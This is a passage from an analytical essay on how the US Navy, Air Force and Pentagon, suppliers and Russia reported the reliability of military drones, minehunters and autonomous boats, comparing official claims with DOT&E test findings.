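DOT&E's account of the method supports that guess. After each mission, operators removed a hard drive from the vehicle and studied the sonar recordings for signs of mines. The Navy counted this analysis as operating time, though the vehicle was out of the water and switched off. If the vehicle spends ten hours at sea and the recordings take another ten to review, it has operated for 20 hours under this rule, and its apparent reliability has doubled.

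The rules for counting failures were generous too. According to DOT&E, they allowed extra maintenance as long as the crew finished it within two hours. They also excluded several critical failures that affected the mission and would have counted in an operational test. The vehicle did not have to carry a realistic load, and it operated in gentle conditions from the shore, where it avoided the strain of being hoisted on and off a ship. DOT&E concluded that the contractor's trial had inflated the vehicle's reliability "by at least a factor of two".

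The way failures were counted made a large difference. A vehicle with a mean time between operational mission failures of 75 hours should fail about 11 times in 850 hours of operation. The Navy's figure of 213.7 hours implies about four failures, and DOT&E's later estimate of 22.7 hours for an upgraded version implies about 37. Assuming a constant failure rate, the chance of completing a 12-hour mission is about 95 per cent at 213.7 hours, 85 per cent at 75 and 59 per cent at 22.7.

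A vehicle that only just met the 75-hour target would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting through 855 hours with four failures or fewer, so the Navy's result, taken at face value, was strong evidence of success. If the hours ashore are excluded, leaving 438 hours of operation, that chance rises to about 31 per cent, and the trial no longer shows with any confidence that the vehicle met its target.

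The autumn trial is even better evidence because both sides scored the same events. The Navy reported 192.5 hours between failures, based on two failures in 385 hours, while DOT&E calculated 31.3. The vehicle would have had to fail twice in about 63 hours, or about 12 times in 385, to produce DOT&E's figure. DOT&E disputed both the hours and the failures, so its figure probably reflects fewer hours and more failures than the Navy counted. Its scoring was not especially harsh, since it counted only failures that the ship's crew could not fully correct without help from repair centres.

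The Navy has a partial defence. DOT&E described the contractor's trial method as the measure defined for the reliability programme, so the programme office may have just reported the number calculated under the programme's rules. But Congress needed to know whether the vehicle would work at sea. DOT&E published its objections early in 2014, before the April report to Congress, and the summary of that report did not mention them.

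The same report said that DOT&E had refused to approve a plan for an operational assessment, and that the programme office agreed there was already enough data on that version of the vehicle. DOT&E, however, said it refused because the vehicle was not the version the Navy meant to send to sea, and because the limits of the test would have prevented it from evaluating key phases of a mission.

### At sea in 2015

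DOT&E told the Pentagon's acquisition board in June 2014 that the system had not shown it could search at the rate the Navy required. In its annual report it called the Navy's reliability analysis "fundamentally flawed". The Pentagon's acquisition chief postponed the production decision, so the favourable figures did not secure the funding. Meanwhile, the Navy upgraded four vehicles and tested them aboard the USS *Independence* from April to August 2015.

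DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, gave his assessment before the trial ended. In a memo of 3 August, which Defense News obtained, he estimated the vehicle's MTBOMF at 25.0 hours and the whole system's at 18.8 hours. He found no statistical evidence of improvement and wrote that reliability had "plateaued nearly a decade ago". He also urged officials not to report the Navy's estimates to Congress or use them for any other purpose.

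The final figures were slightly worse. From September 2014 to August 2015, DOT&E counted 568.1 hours of operation, 25 mission failures caused by the vehicle and 31 failures of the system as a whole. That is an average of 22.7 hours between failures for the vehicle and 18.3 for the system. The 80 per cent confidence interval for the vehicle ran from 17.4 to 30.1 hours, far below the target of 75.

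Because of the breakdowns, the ship recovered its vehicles aboard after only 18 of 24 launches during the 2015 trial. After the other six, support craft towed the vehicles to port, and a ship in a real minefield might have no such help. With four vehicles available, the ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the Navy's planned pace. Shore-based staff spent about 38 hours on maintenance for every hour of minehunting.

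The Navy's own preliminary estimate from the trial was 39 hours between failures, according to USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems With LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015), lower than the 44.4 hours the Navy had estimated before the reliability programme began. But in September, Breaking Defense's *McCain, Reed Push To Replace LCS Mine Drone* (2015) reported that the Navy's testing showed 200 hours. In October, Lockheed put the figure at 117.3 hours, according to Reuters' *Senator McCain* (Shalal, 2015). Averages for the minehunter available in the press that autumn ranged from 18.8 to 200 hours.

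### Cancellation, and the case for the defence

Senators John McCain and Jack Reed, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to the Pentagon in August 2015 urging a review of the alternatives. The Navy commissioned an independent review and in February 2016 accepted its recommendation to stop buying the vehicle. The Pentagon confirmed the cancellation in March, after ten vehicles had been delivered, and a defence official put the saving at $750 million, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin's Remote Minehunting System Cancelled*. By then the programme had cost more than $700 million.

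A Lockheed spokesman still defended the vehicle in USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs* (2016), saying that joint Navy and company teams had largely blamed the 2015 failures on integration with the ship's other equipment, the vehicles' configuration and poor maintenance. Integration is unlikely to have been the main cause, because DOT&E attributed 15 of the system's 17 mission failures in that year's trial to the vehicle itself. The other two explanations are plausible. The vehicles were old, the Navy had been unable to install some upgrades in time, and DOT&E agreed that the crew lacked the training, tools and spare parts for repairs. A better-supported vehicle would probably have failed less often.

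The spokesman also said that the system found mines faster than required. Even if this was true, a commander could learn little from it. As DOT&E had explained a year earlier, the search-rate requirement set no limit on false alarms. It also excluded the time needed to reach the search area and recover from failures.

The Navy was more moderate than Lockheed. By late 2015 it admitted that the vehicles failed too often but believed they could still complete their missions. DOT&E called this "incorrect", pointing to the slow pace of minehunting in the trial. After the cancellation, Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, said that the sonar was "working great" and that the service only needed a better vehicle to tow it. But DOT&E had found that the sonar still did not meet its requirements for judging a mine's depth and avoiding false alarms.

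In its report for fiscal year 2016, DOT&E called the Navy's claims of improved reliability "demonstrably incorrect". The autumn 2013 trial, which both sides scored, is better evidence for this than the 2015 trial, as are the hours of analysis that the Navy had counted as operation. The 2015 trial alone is not enough, because the Navy had made its most striking claims about an earlier version of the vehicle, tested from the shore. The Navy was wrong to claim a large improvement, but a small one remains possible. DOT&E's report for 2013 said that the contractor's tests suggested some growth in reliability, and DOT&E withdrew that concession only after more testing.

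The Navy's review was milder. According to DOT&E, it found that relying on shore-based test measurements had given "a false sense" of the vehicle's maturity and had helped to send it to sea too early. That explanation points to self-deception, and it is believable because officials dropped the third round of improvements and then put the vehicle through a public trial at sea, as though they trusted their own numbers.

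### How well the argument fits the minehunter

Between 2005 and 2008, the Navy's funding for the vehicle did not depend on good results. The Navy placed three orders despite poor tests, much as the Army had continued with the Sergeant York gun. The programme's survival came to depend on reported progress only in 2010, when the Pentagon tied it to a single number. That condition was sensible and gave the Navy a reason to fix the vehicle, but it also gave the programme office a reason to adopt, or at least not to question, a counting method that produced a high score.

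The case gives the strongest support to the premise about control of early data. On three occasions DOT&E published an estimate for the vehicle beside the Navy's:

| Version of the vehicle | Navy's MTBOMF (hours) | DOT&E's MTBOMF (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, at the 2010 review | 44.4 | 21.8 | 2.0 |
| 4.2, shore-based trial, autumn 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| 6.0, partial results, August 2015 | 39 | 25.0 | 1.6 |

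The Navy's estimate of the minehunter's reliability was higher than DOT&E's every time. The gap was widest when the vehicle operated from Lockheed's site in Florida and narrowest once it worked from a warship, by which time DOT&E described the two results as comparable. A failure is hard to leave out of the count when the crew sees the vehicle being towed home. Outsiders also had little information in the early years of the reliability programme, because DOT&E published no annual report on the minehunter between 2008 and the one for 2013.

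The programme eventually lost its budget because of bad news. The U.S. Navy budget document *Remote Minehunting System (RMS)* lists $53.1 million for buying the system in fiscal year 2016 and nothing afterwards. There is much less evidence about careers, and nothing in the record shows that an officer suffered for reporting a failure or was promoted for a high score. The captain listed as responsible in the April 2014 report to Congress had started the job only six weeks earlier and may have inherited the figures in good faith.

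The minehunter was central to the Littoral Combat Ship's mine-clearing equipment, and the Navy was due to retire the older ships and helicopters that cleared mines. Admitting that the minehunter had failed would have left a gap in the Navy's defences and weakened the case for that ship.

Optimism about the vehicle may have delayed a replacement. Gilmore told the Senate in *The Navy's Littoral Combat Ship Program* (2016) that the Navy's mine-warfare office had described an unmanned surface boat in 2012 as a "game changer" and a possible successor. He said officials then "touted" improvements that never materialised and did not make the boat a priority. Gilmore thought that accepting the test data sooner would have saved millions of dollars. Richardson also believed the Navy could have moved to another vehicle earlier, but he blamed the lack of rapid prototyping, a method the Navy has since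 favoured for newer drone boats. Both explanations can be true, because prototypes expose faults only if someone counts the failures properly.

### Global Hawk against the U-2

The Air Force's choice between two high-altitude spy planes fits the argument less neatly, because the service tried to scrap its own drone, the Block 30 version of the Global Hawk. That drone was meant to take over the work of the U-2, a piloted plane that first flew in 1955.

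In the spring of 2011 the Global Hawk programme had a critical cost breach. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that May that Block 30 was not operationally suitable and could not provide the near-continuous surveillance the Air Force wanted, largely because its parts failed too often. In June the Pentagon's acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, nevertheless certified the programme as essential to national security. To do so he had to find that no acceptable alternative would cost less, and the Pentagon estimated that the U-2 would cost about $220 million a year more to operate than the Global Hawk.

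Seven months later the Pentagon announced that it would cancel Block 30 and keep the U-2, saving about $2.5 billion over five years. In its budget plan, it explained that the drone's expected savings had not materialised and that its operating costs would at best match the U-2's. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, added that the U-2 had better sensors in many respects. Congress refused to let the Air Force retire the drones. In February 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel reversed the plan again, proposing to keep the Global Hawk and retire the U-2. He called the decision close and said the drone had become cheaper to operate.

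Changed costs explain the 2014 decision fairly well. The two aircraft cost about the same per flying hour in 2012, and the Global Hawk's cost then fell, partly because the fleet flew more and spread its fixed costs over more hours. Changed costs explain the 2012 decision less well, because an advantage of $220 million a year is unlikely to disappear in seven months. But the two estimates may have covered different things. A comparison of annual operating costs can favour the drone even when a five-year budget, which also includes purchases and upgrades, favours the older plane.

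Changed interests fit the timing of the 2012 reversal better. In June 2011 the programme could survive only if officials found that no acceptable alternative cost less. That August, Congress passed a law capping federal spending, and the Air Force had to find savings. But a tighter budget is a legitimate reason to choose differently, so the timing alone does not show that anyone skewed the figures.

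The claims about performance are more revealing because the arguments changed more than the aircraft did. Schwartz stressed the U-2's sensors in 2012, and Hagel stressed the Global Hawk's range and endurance in 2014. The Global Hawk had always been able to stay up longer than the U-2, and in 2014 it still could not carry some of the U-2's best sensors. Each official cited a real advantage of the aircraft the Pentagon had decided to keep.

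DOT&E measured the Global Hawk against the drone's own requirements, not against the U-2, so its findings could not settle the choice between the two aircraft. The findings show that officials knew about the drone's poor reliability before they certified it in 2011. Wanting to protect the programme may help explain that certification, but it cannot explain why the Air Force wanted to put nearly new drones into storage a few months later. A programme office has one product to defend, while a service's leaders have to choose among several. When budgets are tight, those leaders may have as much reason to emphasise a system's faults as its programme office has to play them down.

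## Fielding deadlines, suppliers and export sales

A public deadline can distort reports even when a programme's budget is safe. Suppose a defence minister promises 3,000 unmanned boats within two years. In month 20, a trial shows that one boat in five stops obeying its operator, and the engineers say they need six months to fix the fault. The programme office can miss the deadline, or it can deliver the boats and update their software later. If it delivers them, it can truthfully announce 3,000 boats without mentioning the fault, because the minister promised a number of boats but not a failure rate.

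Deliveries suit a publicly announced deadline because anyone can count them and the total never falls. But once a senior official has promised a date in public, a failed test threatens that promise instead of just giving the engineers something to work on, and everyone who hears of the failure has a reason to call it minor. Deadlines also get systems built. The Pentagon officials behind Replicator, the best-known recent program with such a deadline, chose a fixed period partly to show sceptics inside the department that it could move quickly.

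### Replicator's two years

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, and their numbers were meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The military services would buy them, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, would coordinate.

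In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, later wrote that a small team first checked that the budget already contained enough suitable designs. Hicks then announced the goal before anyone had chosen the systems, because she expected other officials to weaken it if they heard of it early. Three months after the announcement, Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, still described the funding as uncertain and the details as vague. The Pentagon eventually put the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

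The first deliveries came in May 2024. Hicks said that Replicator was "producing real results", but as Flying's *DOD Confirms First Batch of Replicator Drone Deliveries* noted, she did not say which systems had arrived, how many, or who had them. In January 2025, in her last major speech in office, she said it was "on track to meet our stated goal". That June the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Senate in written testimony that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, which did not specify how many had been delivered.

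T.S. Allen, who ran the first phase of Replicator at DIU until early summer 2025, was more specific. He told a public discussion that August, transcribed in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that the team had delivered hundreds of drones and put "thousands more on contract" by the time he left, and he called this "sort of mission accomplished". Later that month a defence official told DefenseScoop (*DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative*, 2025) that the administration was working to ensure "the successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the forces, but would not discuss status, cost or progress. Over two years the claim had changed from systems in the field to systems on order, and then to a "transition" with no figure given.

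The common claim that the Pentagon fielded hundreds instead of thousands comes from fewer sources than its repetition suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) attributes it to one former defence official and links to the Brookings event, so the official is almost certainly Allen. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, then cited the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop had heard much the same from several current and former officials, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number was classified but seemed to be in the hundreds.

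Allen's count also stopped when he left, about two months before the deadline, when drones were still coming off the production line. Hicks and Sherman suggest that the Pentagon may since have met the goal, but they write "We cannot say for sure" about whether it did so in time. Hicks made the promise, so she has a reason to leave the question open. But if the Pentagon had fielded thousands by August, confirming it would have revealed little to China, since the target was already public, and would have strengthened the deterrent message Hicks wanted to send. Nobody claimed success, which is fair evidence that the effort had fallen short.

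Hicks's forecast may have been honest even though the target was missed. She spoke in January, with seven months left and large orders placed, and events outside her control could have caused the miss. Congress passed no regular defence budget for fiscal year 2025. High winds and wildfires in California interrupted work at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade 600, one of the main Replicator drones.

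The official's use of "proven" in August is harder to defend. According to DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, the Wall Street Journal reported in September that several systems chosen for Replicator had repeatedly failed in tests. The Pentagon had moved the effort to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, with 2027 as the next critical date. The official may have meant only the systems that worked, but without a list, outsiders could not tell. Allen recalled an Army brigade commander who had found the drones to be among his most lethal weapons, but whose staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

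The Pentagon has confirmed some of the systems it bought, including the Switchblade 600 and two drones from the start-up Anduril, and has kept others secret. It also classified its detailed spending plan and its inspector general's evaluation of the first batch. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the chosen systems could do what the US command in the Indo-Pacific needed, which the number delivered does not show. The office issued it on 2 September, within days of the deadline, with no redacted version for the public. Some members of Congress complained that they could learn little about Replicator. But Hicks and Sherman count several dozen briefings for committees, members and staff, so Congress may have known much that the public did not.

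The deadline also gave the Pentagon a reason to buy drones already in production. Aditi Kumar, formerly DIU's second-in-command, told the Brookings audience that some of the money went instead to novel designs that might not succeed, which was a risk once Hicks had promised thousands of systems in two years. Kumar also said that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to direct them all, and that DIU therefore spent heavily on software. If her account is right, DIU resisted, to some extent, the pressure to maximize the number of systems it bought.

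The Pentagon let outsiders follow deliveries in a later programme, Drone Dominance. In 2026 the programme ordered between 1,500 and 3,000 small attack drones of each of 11 designs, and a tracker showed how many had arrived. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* reported that only Neros had completed its order by early July. The company delivered 2,400 drones and received a bonus order for 2,000 more. The tracker shows when deliveries are late, but it counts a drone that will fail on its first flight the same as one that works.

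### The drone boats of 2025

Some of Replicator's money went to small unmanned boats. On 18 June 2025 Admiral James Kilby, then the acting head of the US Navy, visited BlackSea Technologies in Baltimore, which builds a 16-foot drone boat called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, or GARC. The Navy's *Acting Chief of Naval Operations Adm. Jim Kilby Visits BlackSea Technologies* (2025) describes the visit as a chance to explore ways to improve the GARC programme. Kilby said such systems "will play a critical role in the future of naval warfare".

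Five days later a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of a harbour in southern California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A spokesperson for the Navy command involved said in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* that the vessel had received "an inadvertent command", and that the unit had stopped work for a safety review and was adding precautions. The command gave this account within days, and nobody has contradicted it. But it would not confirm the type of vessel, and it did not answer when the reporter asked whether a person or a malfunction was responsible, so outsiders could not tell whether to worry about the software.

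In July the Navy held a test off California to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. One of them stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. BlackSea built one of the boats, and Saronic Technologies, a Texas start-up, built the other. The public learned of the collision on 20 August, when Reuters described videos of it and identified the vessel in the June accident as one of BlackSea's. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. A single anonymous source is weak evidence for the cause, but no named official gave another explanation. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer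 questions about the cause.

In April the Navy office that bought the boats had posted on LinkedIn about a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels, calling it "a major step forward". Someone who followed only the Navy's announcements that spring and summer would have read about the demonstration and the admiral's visit, but probably not about either accident.

The accidents seem to have had consequences for one supplier. Two people told Reuters that DIU had indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which provided autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said that it stood behind the product's safety. Four people said that the Navy had put the buying office under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had dismissed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, before the collision, after its inspector general upheld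 a complaint against him, so his dismissal is poor evidence that anyone was held accountable for the accidents.

The two boatbuilders have fared differently. Defense Daily's *Navy Looks To Cancel Orca XLUUV And GARC USV Programs* reports that a draft Navy plan called for cancelling the GARC because of underperformance. Saronic already had a Navy agreement worth more than $392 million, which DefenseScoop (2026) dates to May 2025, two months before the collision.

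By April 2026 the Navy had a new acquisition office for robotic and autonomous systems, and its head appeared before a Senate subcommittee with a written statement, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026). In the transcript (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), a senator complains that Replicator had "forced the Navy into a one-time buy" of small drone boats, and that the Navy had then planned to cut the effort entirely. If the senator is right, the Navy bought the boats because of the deadline but remained unconvinced that it wanted them.

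The Navy also restarted its plans for larger vessels. The Navy dropped one programme after seven months and replaced it with an open competition, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy Cancels and Reboots its $2.1 Billion Drone Boat Rapid Procurement Program*. In May, the U.S. Navy (2026) announced that entries from seven companies would go to sea trials. In September it ordered 30 vessels from three firms at around $40 million each, according to Ceder's *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (2026). Trevithick's *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (2026) called this an important step in a field where the Navy had "persistently struggled".

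*Saronic Wins Navy Production Contract for 180-Foot Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Saronic won one of these contracts after its vessel, the Marauder, went through more than 140 test scenarios. That is a far better basis for an order than a single showcase. If all 140 had been independent trials without a failure, a buyer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about 2 per cent. But the buyer would need to know how many scenarios the vessel failed, as well as how many it went through.

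### When failure is what testing is for

On a Brookings panel the day after the Reuters story appeared, Aditi Kumar gave the standard defence of such accidents. She said the department was learning a lot and "blowing up some boats", "but that's what testing is". General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, argued there for giving troops a 60 per cent solution quickly and letting them find out what works.

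They are right about developmental testing. A programme that never reports a failure may be avoiding hard tests, and if every crash brings a scandal, managers will choose easier tests. This defence is sound when testers set out to find faults, record each failure, and repeat the test after the repair. It also requires officials to say publicly that the machine is unfinished for as long as that is true, and the buyer to hold back large orders until the results are in, which the Navy did not do with the Remote Minehunting System.

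The California boats met these conditions only in part. Reuters described the July event as a showcase. The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of GARCs a month. Hicks had insisted in 2024 that Replicator ran its approvals in parallel but was not "building fighter jets before the design is done". That distinction holds better for the boats' hulls than for the software meant to run them as a group. In the Navy's favour, engineers can correct software after delivery more cheaply than they can rebuild a hull, and the pause in the L3Harris contract suggests that someone acted on what the tests revealed. This defence fits the June accident less well, because the captain was only towing a vessel out of harbour and the vessel's engine was not supposed to be running.

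Hicks and Sherman point to an earlier success, the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. It tested the trucks while it was still producing and fielding them, and GAO judged in 2009 that this had worked. But GAO also noted that the truck programme relied only on proven technology, whereas uncrewed boats that coordinate with each other were still unproven in 2025.

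### The middle-tier route

A deadline also gives officials a reason to prefer whichever buying route requires the fewest tests. In 2015 Congress created the middle tier of acquisition for prototypes and mature designs that a service can field within about five years. Middle-tier efforts skip many of the steps required of traditional programmes. They also fall outside the legal category of major programmes, which need a DOT&E report before full production. DOT&E can still add a middle-tier effort to its oversight list, and in fiscal year 2024 it received $10.6 million to oversee more of them.

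As of February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The DOT&E staff who assess individual weapons told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. In live-fire tests, testers shoot at a system to see how well it and its crew survive.

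This was a concern about what the services might do, not a report that one had done it. It came from an office that had just lost much of its staff, so the people who voiced it had a reason to stress the danger. Many of the 95 or so efforts not on the list may be too small to deserve a Pentagon-level review. The services' own test agencies can still examine them, but those agencies belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

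The staff also warned GAO that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The lack of documentation would make official claims harder to check. Outsiders could compare the Navy's figures for its minehunter with DOT&E's, but if nobody independent assesses a weapon, they have only the service's claim. In its letter to Congress, GAO asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit legal duty to oversee middle-tier programmes in some form.

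Besides the middle tier, another fast route is the "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from many procurement rules, which Saronic used for its 2025 deal. The Pentagon uses such agreements to attract companies that have never sold to it before, and many of those companies depend on investors.

### Suppliers and their investors

Traditional arms contractors develop weapons largely with government money, but many newer firms use investors' money and hope for orders afterwards, so they need good news even before their first large contract. Reuters reported in August 2025 that investors had recently valued Saronic at $4 billion, although it had yet to announce a major contract. Anduril, which makes drones and a command program called Lattice, reached a valuation of $30 billion that June in a $2.5 billion funding round that was oversubscribed eight times, according to The Daily Upside's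 *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. A successful demonstration helps such a firm with both the military and its investors, and a public crash can hurt it with both.

The buyer may share the supplier's wish for publicity. Hicks and Sherman recall that many companies wanted to advertise their part in Replicator, and that DIU pressed for more announcements than the department made because it was trying to build the private sector's confidence in Pentagon reforms. Suppliers also have a reason not to criticise a customer openly. When several executives anonymously attacked Replicator in Politico in December 2023, Christian Brose, a senior executive at Anduril, told them on LinkedIn to "lend a hand" and, with an expletive, to shut up. The Pentagon later announced two Anduril drones among its Replicator purchases, though nothing suggests that his remark influenced the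 choice.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters each reported on Anduril's test failures. Anduril's Ghost-X, a small unmanned helicopter, had fallen to the ground during Army training in Germany that January. In May more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. In August a mechanical fault damaged the engine of the company's unmanned fighter before a planned test flight. Two Altius drones, which can carry munitions, crashed in Air Force tests in November. One fell about 2.4 kilometres, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Ukrainian personnel told Reuters that the Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

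Some of these failures are more serious than others. A boat that stops when something goes wrong may be working as designed, since stopping is usually safer than carrying on. But a stopped boat is useless in a fight, and the July collision showed that it can endanger other boats.

Anduril's spokeswoman called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the Altius had logged more than 2,000 hours in tests and deployments. DroneXL pointed out that she gave no success rate, and one cannot be calculated from hours alone. Her statement is consistent with two crashes in 2,000 hours, an average of one every 1,000 hours, or with 40 crashes, an average of one every 50.

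After Reuters asked for comment, the company published a blog post acknowledging failures of the Altius, the Ghost and Lattice, and called them "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process". The Wall Street Journal's *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025) seems to take its title from a similar admission. The blog post was more candid than the Navy's silence about its boats, but it came only after reporters had found the failures. A company can also admit that it fails often in general more easily than it can say how often one product fails.

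A handful of crashes cannot show that Anduril's products are worse than its rivals', because a company that runs hundreds of tests will have more failures than one that runs ten. The argument that failures are a normal part of development is stronger for the unmanned fighter, which had not yet flown, than for the Altius and the Ghost. Anduril had been sending drones to Ukraine since 2022, including around 100 of the Altius, and soldiers at war need to know how a drone performs before they depend on it. The Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million, on the day of the Air Force demonstration in November, so it almost certainly decided to buy them without waiting for the result.

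### Russia's Uran-9

A government that exports weapons has foreign customers to impress as well as its own public. The Uran-9 is a Russian tracked robot, about the size of a small tank, with a 30-millimetre cannon and machine guns. Operators control it by radio, from up to three kilometres away according to its designers, and it has only a limited ability to act alone if the signal drops.

Bendett (2018) wrote in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* that Russia had advertised the combat potential of the Uran-9 robot for two years. Defence minister Sergei Shoigu said in 2018 that mass production of ground combat robots "may start already this year", and a deputy minister confirmed that Russia had tested the Uran-9 in Syria. SOFREP, an American military news site, reported Russian officials' claims that the robot had been a success there, but doubted them and linked such claims to weapons that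 Russia hoped to sell abroad.

Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a defence ministry institute, gave a very different account at a military conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports his findings. Among low buildings, operators could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away, at most a sixth of the advertised distance. They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon was slow to fire six times and failed completely once. It could fire only when the vehicle stood still, and the running gear needed frequent repairs. Anisimov concluded that Russia's combat robots could not yet do their job in conventional fighting. According to Bendett, he expected unmanned ground systems to remain ineffective in combat for another 10 to 15 years, except perhaps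 in assaults on fixed positions.

Here the criticism came from inside the ministry, which may have had its own reasons for it. Bendett thought the report might reflect the ministry's attitude to Russian manufacturers, who, like American ones, sometimes promote a product before it is proven in the field. A ministry that wants better robots from its suppliers benefits from a frank list of faults. Bendett added the caution "if true", but he found some support for the list in a Russian test video that showed the robot firing its machine guns on the move and its cannon only when stationary.

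Task & Purpose reported that Russia's army was adopting the Uran-9 anyway about six months after the conference. Engineers may have repaired the worst faults by then, but outsiders cannot check because Russia publishes nothing like DOT&E's annual reports. The ministry's institute knew of the faults by April 2018 at the latest, so any official who called the Syrian trial a success after that was contradicting the ministry's own evidence. The evidence that officials did so to promote exports is weaker. SOFREP inferred that motive from Russia's general habits, but the praise could also be explained by national pride or by a minister never having seen Anisimov's findings.

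## Rivalry between the services

Interservice rivalry is competition between branches of the same armed forces for missions, money and personnel. Programme offices, suppliers and ministers with a deadline to meet mostly gain from good news about a machine, but a service can also gain from bad news about another service's machine.

Rivalry can push two services towards opposite claims about the same automation. Suppose an air force and an army fly almost identical drones. Trained pilots land the air force's drones by hand, while the army's enlisted soldiers let software do it. If the software lands more safely, the air force will struggle to justify its expensive pilots, and the army has a better case for running its own fleet. If the pilots land more safely, the air force has a better case for running both fleets. The US Air Force and Army had roughly this argument between about 2005 and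 2010.

### Who should fly a drone

The Air Force's Predator was a propeller-driven surveillance drone that could carry missiles, and the Army's Sky Warrior was a newer version of it. *Army and Air Force Unmanned Air Reconnaissance* (Springer, 2009), a thesis by an Air Force officer, rates the two aircraft as comparable in performance. The services differed mainly in how they operated them. *Joint Doctrine for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Buchanan, 2010) reports that the Air Force insisted on qualified pilots. From 2003 these pilots flew most of each mission by satellite from the United States, while a small team in the war zone handled takeoff and landing. The Army sent enlisted operators to the war zone with the units they supported, and gave them point-and-click controls and automatic takeoff and landing. Buchanan, an Air Force major, concluded that this technology greatly reduced the need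 for manual flying skills.

The services also fought over who would control the aircraft. In March 2007 the head of the Air Force, General Michael Moseley, proposed that his service take charge of all medium- and high-altitude drones. He argued that this would streamline buying and using them. The other service chiefs opposed this, and the Army told the House Armed Services Committee that control by a single service would make drones less effective in combat. The same year, the Pentagon directed the Army and Air Force to merge the Predator and Sky Warrior programmes, using the Army's aircraft as the basis. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed Moseley and the Air Force's civilian secretary. The main reason was the service's management of nuclear weapons, but Springer writes that its failure to supply enough drones contributed.

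Automatic landing mattered in this dispute because it weakened the argument that only an air force had the people to fly large drones. In The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*, an Army sergeant who flew drones in Iraq said the Air Force had been trying to take them from the Army "as a matter of principle". But the Air Force did not object to automatic landing in general, since its own Global Hawk landed that way. In early 2009, before the public row over landing, it also began training officers who were not pilots to fly drones. Professional pride may have slowed the Air Force's adoption of automatic landing on the Predator, but it cannot have been an absolute barrier.

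### What Young's figures mean

On 27 April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing procurement chief, told reporters that the Air Force had not budgeted for automatic landing on the Predator even though "we've lost a third of the Predators we've ever bought". He blamed a significant fraction of the losses on the ground control station or on how pilots used it or flew the aircraft. *No Robot in the Loop Here!* (2009), a post on Military.com, reproduced figures that his spokesman then sent to reporters. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A mishaps, the most serious American accident category. Human error accounted for 36 per cent of those mishaps, or about 23 aircraft, and many of the errors involved problems with the ground station. About 15 per cent "of the total" were destroyed while landing.

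The spokesman's last figure, 15 per cent, could refer to the 195 Predators bought (about 29 aircraft) or to the 65 lost (about ten). The second reading is almost certainly right. GCN, a trade publication on government technology, reported that 15 per cent of the accidents occurred during landing. Defense Daily quoted Young as telling reporters that automatic landing could have avoided "probably a sixth" of the losses, which is about 11.

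Automatic landing could therefore have saved at most about ten Predators in 15 years, or 5 per cent of those the Air Force had bought. The number was probably lower, because software cannot restart a dead engine on the final approach. If human error caused the same share of landing losses as of all losses, the number would be about four. But human error probably caused a larger share of landing losses, because pilots have the least time to recover from a mistake when landing, so an estimate between four and ten seems reasonable.

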